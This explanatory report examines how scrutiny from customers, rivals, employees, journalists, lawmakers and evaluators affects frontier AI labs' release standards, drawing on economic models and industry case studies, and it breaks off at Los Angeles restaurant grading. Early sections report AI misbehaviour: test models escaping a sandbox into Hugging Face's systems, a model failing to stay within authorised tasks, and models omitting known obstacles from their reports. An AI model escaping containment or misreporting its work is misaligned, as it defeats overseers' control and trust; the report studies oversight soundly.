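# How competitive and public scrutiny affects the release standards of frontier AI labs

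## Release standards and who watches them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a lab offers a new model to outsiders, its staff test the model, add safeguards and decide whether it is safe enough. The release standard is the set of tests the model must pass and the safeguards it must have before release. A few recent laws limit what a lab may do here, but for the most part the lab writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

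Scrutiny means attention from people outside the release decision who can notice a fault and penalize the lab for it. Whether scrutiny makes labs more careful is hard to establish, partly because outsiders cannot see much of the work that precedes a release.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards at each boundary between these stages.

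During research, staff train and test the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what the model can reach. At this stage, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring and trains its frontier models without live internet access. A Japanese news report on the same document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

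Internal deployment begins when employees start using the model for their ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Before allowing this, staff test the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can catch it misbehaving. Some tests replay records of earlier coding sessions to see how the new model would have acted.

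Most people use "release" to mean external deployment. Before deploying a model externally, OpenAI runs further evaluations, attacks its safeguards with automated tools, reviews the alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After the release, it looks for misuse across customer accounts.

A release standard covers only a model's release to the public, and a model can do damage well before then. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had never been available to the public broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

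A lab sets out its rules for release decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of these policies included conditions for halting a release.

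Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a test result can block a release. Evaluators ask whether the model would help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would have. If it would, the model has reached the "High" threshold, and OpenAI may not release it until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests of behaviour can also block a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done, according to the company's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

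The word "sufficiently" leaves a good deal of room for judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, a board committee oversees the process, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which some labs call a model card, reporting on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is fairly candid. OpenAI placed both models at "Critical", its highest threshold, for cybersecurity, and released them behind what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It also disclosed that the models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that it had adjusted which requests they refuse after finding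 them easier to manipulate. Outsiders can learn a lot from such a document, but the lab chooses which results to include, and readers have to take the adequacy of the safeguards largely on trust.

### Who can see what

Customers can tell when a model botches a task and, with more effort, when it misreports what it did, and they can switch to another lab. Because they cannot tell whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, they mostly penalize labs for faults that show up in daily use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that where buyers cannot check safety claims, a careless lab can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less doing it.

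Investors are not much better placed than the public to judge a lab's release standards. They read the same public documents, plus whatever the lab tells them in private, and they can withhold money or charge more for it. Insurers have similar information but less precise ways to respond, and some have excluded AI-related harm from their policies altogether.

Rival labs have expertise that customers and investors lack. They can run their own tests on a competitor's released model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have formally assessed each other's systems. A rival can also win customers who leave because of a fault, or make a safety promise that the competitor then has to match. But it cannot see the standard that the competitor applies internally. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI complaining of this problem.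 The company says it chose to pause its own training despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs held themselves to anything comparable.

Employees see more than the other groups that watch release standards. Most have no part in the release decision, but they may know the test results, read the internal messages and hear the arguments before a launch. They can object, resign or talk to a reporter. Outside investigators value them for this reason. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

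Journalists see little at first hand and depend on everyone else in this list, but they can publish things that no system card would contain. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions press reports in early 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Reporters cannot fine a lab or cancel a contract, so any penalty comes from readers who can.

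Lawmakers can force labs to disclose their safety practices. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Officials can also sue. California did so in November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues note, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is fairly direct evidence of outsiders changing what a lab does, although the labs volunteered for the testing.

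Outside evaluators are organisations that specialise in testing models and, less often, the companies behind them. Most get the same access as an ordinary user. OpenAI is a partial exception. On 16 November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would work with its internal models and systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, but OpenAI keeps some control over what Apollo publishes. According to the conditions Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.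 If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

Critics thought this was too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview (the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI). Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even on better terms, an evaluator's main sanction is to publish its findings, and it relies on the lab's goodwill for future access.

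### Disclosure, commitment and conduct

Scrutiny can affect what a lab publishes (disclosure), what it promises (commitment), and what it does (conduct). One often changes without the others, so a change in one is not a reliable sign of change in the others.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the announcement mentions no new test that a model would have to pass.

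Labs can also promise more than they deliver. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's practice did not change for two months. It then gave the four assessors access on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

In the opposite case, a lab acts first and publishes later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so it paused employees' access. It did this without rewriting its safety framework, which it was still only planning to update a month later.

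Some of these levels are easier to observe than others, which skews the evidence. Anyone can check whether a system card exists. Promises are harder to check because many are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve companies' policies, found that they tend to commit to "developing" safeguards rather than specifying them in advance. It is hard to show that a lab has broken such a commitment. Conduct is harder still to check, because an outsider needs either inside access or the lab's word. Research on scrutiny will therefore tend to find effects on disclosure, whether or not the effects are strongest there.

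### When to credit scrutiny with a change

Suppose that a lab tightens its release standard a few weeks after a public embarrassment. The embarrassment may have been the cause, or the lab may have been about to do it anyway. Three questions help to tell these apart:

1. Did the change follow exposure?
2. Did labs that were not exposed change as well?
3. Did the lab have another sufficient reason, such as a law, a lawsuit or its own test results?

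On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had put a two-week pause on one kind of training for models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold.

The announcement came four weeks after the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, which is consistent with public exposure having prompted it. But OpenAI may have been responding to the break-in itself. Its staff had been handling it as a security incident since 5 July, roughly a fortnight before the public heard about it, and the company says it halted some research work immediately afterwards. That first step may well have come before any public reaction. Timing can also hide an effect of scrutiny. A lab that expects an audit may fix a fault before anyone exposes it, and a test that looks for change after exposure will miss this.

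Comparing labs is meant to rule out common causes. If every lab slowed down at once, the most likely explanation would be something they all faced, such as models growing more dangerous. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that they did not, which is some evidence that scrutiny affects release standards. But Meta is a poor comparison because it and Anthropic had also revealed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during testing, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Labs also read the same news, and one may tighten its standard because it has watched a competitor suffer. The comparison would count this as evidence against the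 effect of scrutiny, even though scrutiny caused the change. There are also too few frontier labs to resolve the question statistically.

OpenAI itself gave another reason for the slowdown. It had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and since April 2025 its framework had required safeguards during development at that level. Under its own rules, OpenAI would have had to add safeguards even if nobody outside the company had heard about Hugging Face. Scrutiny might still explain the speed or extent of the slowdown, but it can't explain all of it.

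It is just as hard to tell what prompted the embedded assessments. Mowshowitz reads Altman's pledge as a response to a similar one from Anthropic, which would mean pressure from a rival. OpenAI also tied the programme to the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. California filed its lawsuit in the same week as the announcement, probably too late to have caused it unless OpenAI expected the suit.

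Asking what other reasons a lab had for changing its release standards will sometimes understate the effect of scrutiny. Legislators often act because the public is angry, and a lab may have built a test because outsiders criticised it for not having one. In such cases scrutiny contributed indirectly, but the change is attributed to the law or the test result. The lab's own explanation is useful evidence but not decisive, since a company has reasons to present a change that others forced on it as its own idea.

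## Why being watched could change a release decision

Economists have asked since the early 1980s why a company would sell a good product when buyers can't tell it from a bad one until they have paid. Their answers explain how scrutiny might make a lab more careful, and why it might not.

### Reputation as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market in which no court or regulator enforces promises about quality and managers care only about money. A company can cheat by selling poor goods at the price of good ones. But if it cheats one customer, all the others find out and nobody buys from it again.

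The threat of losing future sales keeps a company honest only if its price is far enough above cost. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product, an honest company makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by forfeiting them and will always cheat. Buyers expect this and pay only for the poor product. To keep the company honest, the future profit it forfeits when buyers catch it cheating must be worth more than the one-time gain. At an interest rate of 5% per period, that holds as long as one period of cheating earns less than 21 times as much as one period of honest trade.

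A lab would be cheating if it released a model with less testing than its customers assume. A lab that loses money today may still have a strong reason not to cheat if it expects large profits later. A price war between labs would reduce those expected profits, so competition can weaken the incentive to be careful even when no lab is rushing to release.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1983, calculated the profit margin needed to keep a seller from lowering quality. If buyers always discover the quality after one period, the margin must equal the interest rate multiplied by what the seller would save by dropping to the lowest legal quality. As an invented example, if a careful product costs $100 to make, the worst legal one costs $60, and interest is 10% per period, the margin must be $4. If buyers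 have only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the quality in each period, it must be $40. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

A legal minimum for quality reduces what a seller can save by cheating, so a smaller margin is enough to deter it.

Both models rely on customers to punish the firm, which is a problem when the people harmed are not customers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents of this kind.

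### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published a second argument, about sellers who can prove how good their product is but don't have to.

Suppose that labs' safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, and that each lab knows its own score and can prove it for free but can't fake one. If every lab kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so any lab scoring above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those labs had published, the silent ones would all be between 0 and 50, and outsiders would lower their estimate to 25. Every lab above 25 would then want to publish too, and this would continue until only the lowest-scoring lab had nothing to gain. Outsiders would therefore be right to treat silence as a sign of a terrible score.

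*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) recounts how later economists worked out when this fails. One case is when disclosure harms the lab that discloses. If publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 10 points in the example, labs that score below 20 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell the mediocre ones from the worst. Publishing might give away a trade secret, or a detailed account of a dangerous capability might help somebody use it.

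The argument also fails if outsiders don't know whether the company has anything to disclose, which seems the more serious problem for AI. A lab that says nothing about a test may have had a bad result or may never have run it, and a lab can avoid a bad result by not testing. If the law required the test, a lab could no longer explain its silence by saying it hadn't run one.

Finally, outsiders must be able to check what a lab publishes. If a careless lab makes the same safety claims as a careful one, as in Brundage and colleagues' example, and outsiders can't tell the two apart, the process stops at its first step.

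Even where the argument works, it explains only what labs disclose, because the scores are already set. Scrutiny changes a lab's conduct if the lab expects to have to publish a bad score and fixes the model first.

### A rule for delaying a release

The reputation argument suggests a simple rule for a lab that could hold a model back for more testing. Delay pays if

(q0 − q1) × v × R > C

Here q0 is the chance that the model has a serious fault if the lab releases it now, and q1 is the chance after more testing. If the model has a fault, v is the chance that outsiders find it and trace it to the lab. R is what the lab then loses in sales, lawsuits and reputation, and C is the cost of the delay.

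In an invented example, more testing would cut the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 4%, the delay would cost the lab $50 million, and exposure of a fault would cost it $2 billion. If outsiders were certain to find any fault, the delay would save the lab 6% of $2 billion, or $120 million, on average. The delay is therefore worth $50 million only if the chance that outsiders would find a fault is more than about 42%.

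Suppose that a rival is about to launch a similar model, which doubles the cost of delay to $100 million. The lab will wait only if v exceeds about 83%. But the rival may also have a better safety record. Customers who hear about a fault can then switch to a safer product, so R rises to, say, $3 billion, which lowers the threshold to about 56%.

A rival therefore increases both what the lab loses by delaying and the damage it suffers from exposure. In this example the first effect is stronger, so the lab needs closer scrutiny to justify waiting than it would without a rival. If R had doubled along with C, the two effects would have cancelled out.

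A lab can also respond to scrutiny by making itself harder to scrutinize. Suppose v is 60% in the original case, before the rival appears. The delay saves $72 million on average and costs $50 million, a net gain of $22 million. Alternatively, the lab could release the model immediately, without making it any safer, and halve v by publishing less and giving evaluators narrower access. That would save $60 million on average, so the lab would gain more than by delaying if these restrictions cost less than $38 million.

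### Racing, and holding back together

The rule treats the rival's launch date as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which every team responds to the others.

Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and success is worth 1 to the winner. The value of that success to the losers depends on the "enmity" between teams, falling from 1 at zero enmity to 0 at full enmity.

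If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ is the range over which skill varies. More teams or more enmity make everyone less careful. A wider range of skill makes them more careful, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity with μ = 2:

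| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Making every team's skill public tends to increase risk, because the leader can see how close the next team is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between two such teams reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. In some cases, such as when enmity is low and skill matters little, making everyone's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

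The model deals with knowledge of skill, but scrutiny of labs covers both skill and safety. A public ranking of the most capable AI models shows labs how close their rivals are, which may make them hurry. Publicity about faults raises v and should slow them down. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this second kind of scrutiny, so teams in their model face no penalty for low safety unless disaster strikes. They also assume a single race with one prize, whereas labs release models repeatedly.

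Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when labs would hold back together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They describe a race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem: every lab would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful itself. A lab does better to be careful if

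p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance, in its own estimate, that its rival will be careful. The lab gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Raising p, a or b makes care more attractive, and so does lowering c or d.

Suppose a lab's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only the lab is careful, 8 if only the lab cuts corners, and 4 if both cut corners. The lab will then be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful. If scrutiny lowers the payoff for cutting corners alone from 8 to 6, that threshold falls to 50%. But if that payoff is above 10, the lab will cut corners however much it trusts its rival.

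OpenAI complained that it had paused training without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. In these terms, it didn't know p. Some safety frameworks have competitor clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards because of what rivals do, which protects the lab from having to accept b.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which also gain from releasing products quickly, haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made failures expensive. They think these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because the harm often falls on third parties and partly because even the developer may not know how risky its system is. Scrutiny may not change an overconfident lab's decision. If the lab in the earlier example believed that testing would cut the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8%, it wouldn't think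 a $50 million delay was worth the cost, even if outsiders were certain to find every fault.

The argument's main stated assumption is that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's mistakes, and if that matters more in AI than being first, labs have less reason to race. Repeated dealings between labs also weaken the incentive to race, because a lab that cuts corners today can expect its rivals to retaliate.

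### When one lab's accident hurts them all

The rule assumes that outsiders blame the right lab. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't tell companies apart, one company's poor quality costs the whole industry sales. Tirole (1996) developed this into a model of group reputation in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. In his model, outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past behavior. A member's incentive to behave well therefore depends partly on what other members did before it.

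Trout applies the idea to AI, arguing that an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the reputation of every frontier lab, including those not involved.

Shared blame weakens each lab's incentive to be careful. Suppose four labs split the $2 billion loss equally, whichever of them caused it. The lab considering a delay now stands to lose only $500 million, so more testing saves it at most $30 million, and it won't spend $50 million on that. The same testing could save the four labs together up to $120 million.

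A careful lab has a reason to worry about its rivals' standards if it also suffers when one of them fails. It might share its safety tests, press for common rules or support a law that binds everyone. But scrutiny that compares labs by name puts more of the loss on the lab that caused it.

### How punishment can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad. They found that punishing it can make some companies say less.

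In the model, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. The manager may learn the results before investors do, but investors can't tell whether this has happened. An activist looks harder at companies that publish only good news and penalizes those it catches hiding bad news.

Without the activist, a company with one success and one failure would publish the success and keep quiet about the failure. With the activist watching, it is safer to publish both or neither. If investors expected little of the company, it will publish both, because they would take silence to mean something worse. A company with a good reputation may do better to publish neither, because investors will assume it has no results yet and keep their high expectations. The pressure therefore leads companies with poor prospects to disclose more and some with good prospects to disclose less.

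Lyon and Maxwell give the example of BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming and was a target for activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon had spent years casting doubt on climate change and attracted less attention from the activists.

A lab that publishes a detailed system card takes a similar risk. When OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6.2 models more often left known obstacles out of their reports, it gave critics something to quote, whereas a lab with no system card gives them less to work with. If critics want more disclosure, they have to criticize silence at least as harshly as an incomplete report, and they need to know which tests the lab has run. Lyon and Maxwell recommend something close to this, policies that encourage companies to adopt good internal systems for tracking their environmental effects, which would make it harder for those companies to plead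 ignorance.

Their model assumes that each company's actual record is fixed, so it does not show whether the silent companies become cleaner. How often scrutiny backfires is an empirical question. LSE (2016) describes data on thousands of companies from 46 countries, in which scrutiny from civil society was a key influence on whether companies disclosed selectively.

### Who pays for the watching

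Two related papers from 2025 use evolutionary game theory to examine whether journalists and other commentators would do the work of finding faults, and whether that would be enough to make AI developers careful. In this approach, people copy whichever strategies work best, and researchers track which ones spread.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models self-interested users, developers, regulators and commentators. A commentator can either investigate at a cost and always be right, or guess for free. Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. If all users follow the commentators and guesses are wrong half the time, investigating is worthwhile only when the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong total more than twice the cost of investigating.

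When those rewards are too small, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads. When commentators reliably investigate developers, developers build safely even without an effective regulator. Regulators then stop checking, so nobody would be watching if the commentators later stopped too. If commentators investigate the regulators instead, the regulators have more reason to do their job.

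Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) left regulators out of their model in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* to see what media could do alone. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, pay to follow a careful outlet, or follow a free one whose verdicts are random. In the baseline case, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, safety costs it 0.1, and the careful outlet is right 90% of the time. These payoffs imply that safety is worthwhile for the developer once about 31% of users follow the careful outlet. If that outlet were right only 60% of the time, safety wouldn't be worthwhile even if every user followed it.

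Good behaviour in this model tends to rise and fall in a cycle. As careful media make developers safer, users have less reason to pay for the information and start adopting everything. Unsafe developers then take advantage, which makes careful reporting valuable again. Cooperation broke down when the cost of safety exceeded roughly 0.25 or the cost of careful reporting exceeded roughly 0.35.

Starting conditions also mattered. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting combinations of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. This outcome may not be permanent, since simulated populations of 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried a new strategy at random consistently moved out of it.

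The developers in this model don't race each other to market, so a rival's upcoming launch never makes safety more expensive. The model also covers only harm to the user, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation. People who read that a chatbot gives bad medical advice have a selfish reason to stop using it, but they have much less reason to stop if they read that it could help a stranger build a weapon.

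## What happened when other industries came under scrutiny, 1979 to 2020

Economic theory doesn't settle whether scrutiny makes a company more careful, because the answer depends on who notices a fault and who can penalize the company for it. Older industries offer evidence on both points because they left records of measurable outcomes, such as toxic emissions, hospital admissions, safety violations and the days software companies took to fix a flaw.

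### Nuclear operators and their private ranking

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors visit each plant and rate how well its staff run it. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged the institute a surprising success of self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' sense that each company's future depended on how the others behaved.

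INPO keeps its ratings from the public, so the pressure comes from other operators. In a closed session at its annual conference for senior executives, the chief executives see the companies ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The chief executive of the lowest-ranked company is in the room with peers whose businesses would suffer if one of that company's plants had an accident.

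A bad assessment from INPO can have regulatory and financial consequences as well as embarrass people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs operators money even if the regulator never sees it.

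It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the pressure worked but not of how large its effect was. Every American operator joined, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare with the members. The government was also tightening its own rules at the time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to diagnose faults at particular plants, and to the stricter regulation and enforcement that followed the accident.

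### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The American chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most of the industry's output, adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

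This is a common reaction to public distrust. Jennifer Nash studied such codes across American trade associations and found that they appeared only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Public pressure therefore produced a commitment, and King and Lenox tested whether it also changed conduct.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described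 the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the program. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry, then scored companies by how far their factories were above or below that level.

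Companies that were large, well known or had worse scores were more likely to join Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and starting emissions. The gap of 0.045 points a year was statistically significant but small, since yearly changes in the measure had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but companies outside the program accounted for most of the acceleration after 1990. Their yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

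King and Lenox were more confident that the program had not helped its members than that it had made them worse. When they compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the gap was no longer significant, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. All of the models left most of the variation in improvement unexplained.

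They suggest two ways the program could have produced this pattern. Membership may have made companies look alike, so a poor performer could join and point to its membership if something went wrong. Responsible Care may also have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined, so that scrutiny worked on the non-members instead. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

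### Why INPO may have worked better

Both industries relied on executives' embarrassment in front of their peers. The chemical association considered shaming its most effective tool and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could find the laggards. Peer pressure alone therefore can't explain why one program has a much better reputation than the other. The arrangements around it were quite different:

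| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a company | INPO's inspectors | The company itself |
| What a poor performer risks | A report to the regulator, higher premiums | Offers of help, and expulsion in theory |
| Number of companies | Few | About 180 |
| Competition between them | Reduced by regulation | Ordinary commercial competition |

Inspection probably matters most, since the other penalties depend on it. Executives can't shame a lagging company, and an insurer can't charge it more, if they know only what it reports about itself. A regulator in the background also matters, because it can close a plant, which a trade association can't do. Antitrust law also limits how far companies may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement, which left the chemical association with fewer options.

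King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be a regulator, an independent certifier, or journalists and campaigners with good data. This is a hypothesis drawn from two industries that differed in several ways, but people who studied other programs came to similar views. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), an Australian study, also found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more effective programs discipline their members through campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

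By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. If so, outsiders helped change the industry's rules by publishing a comparison of members and non-members, after a decade of meetings had failed to change them.

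### Software companies and the threat of publication

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can report it privately to the vendor or tell the public. Publication warns users but also informs attackers, so the vendor has to fix the flaw quickly. Security researchers have long argued that vendors neglect flaws that nobody else knows about.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated that once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

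A later analysis of their data, The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016), makes the effect less certain. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to fix than those known only to the vendor. The post suggests this may be because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private disclosure lengthened the wait for a patch by 35% on average, but it calls the quality of the model very poor.

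That 35% appears to have the wrong sign. In the type of model the blog used, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the average coefficient for private disclosure is positive. At average severity, the printed results imply that vendors fixed privately reported flaws faster in 2001 and 2002 and more slowly in 2003. The reanalysis therefore doesn't support the original finding, although its author thought it did, and the model fits too poorly to refute that finding.

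Rivals are a separate source of pressure. The same flaw often affects several companies' products, because they share code or follow the same technical standard. Any other affected vendor, even one in a different market, may patch it first and thereby reveal the flaw to attackers. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, estimated that this threat brought a patch forward by about 24 days. A direct competitor adds the risk that customers will compare the two companies and punish the slower one, which they estimated brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. Vendors that sold more of the product also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% of extra sales.

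Arora, Forman and colleagues again found that both rivals and non-rivals affected patching times in the final version of their study, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010). One reason for caution is that a flaw shared by many vendors may be more important than one in a single product, so vendors might have rushed to fix it anyway.

*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied web browsers, which are free to users and compete on quality. It examined flaws discovered and patched between 2007 and 2016 and found that browser vendors responded faster when the market was more concentrated, although the benefit shrank if one vendor was too dominant. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors also patched faster when they were under legislative pressure.

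Patching is an unusually favorable case for competition because a vendor that releases a patch before its rival both protects its users and wins customers. Being careful before releasing a new AI model usually takes longer, so a rival's speed pushes a lab to take less care. The patching studies are therefore better evidence about how quickly a lab will fix a known fault in a released model than about how long it will test a model before release.

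### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result as a letter grade in the window. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998, although each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to require display.

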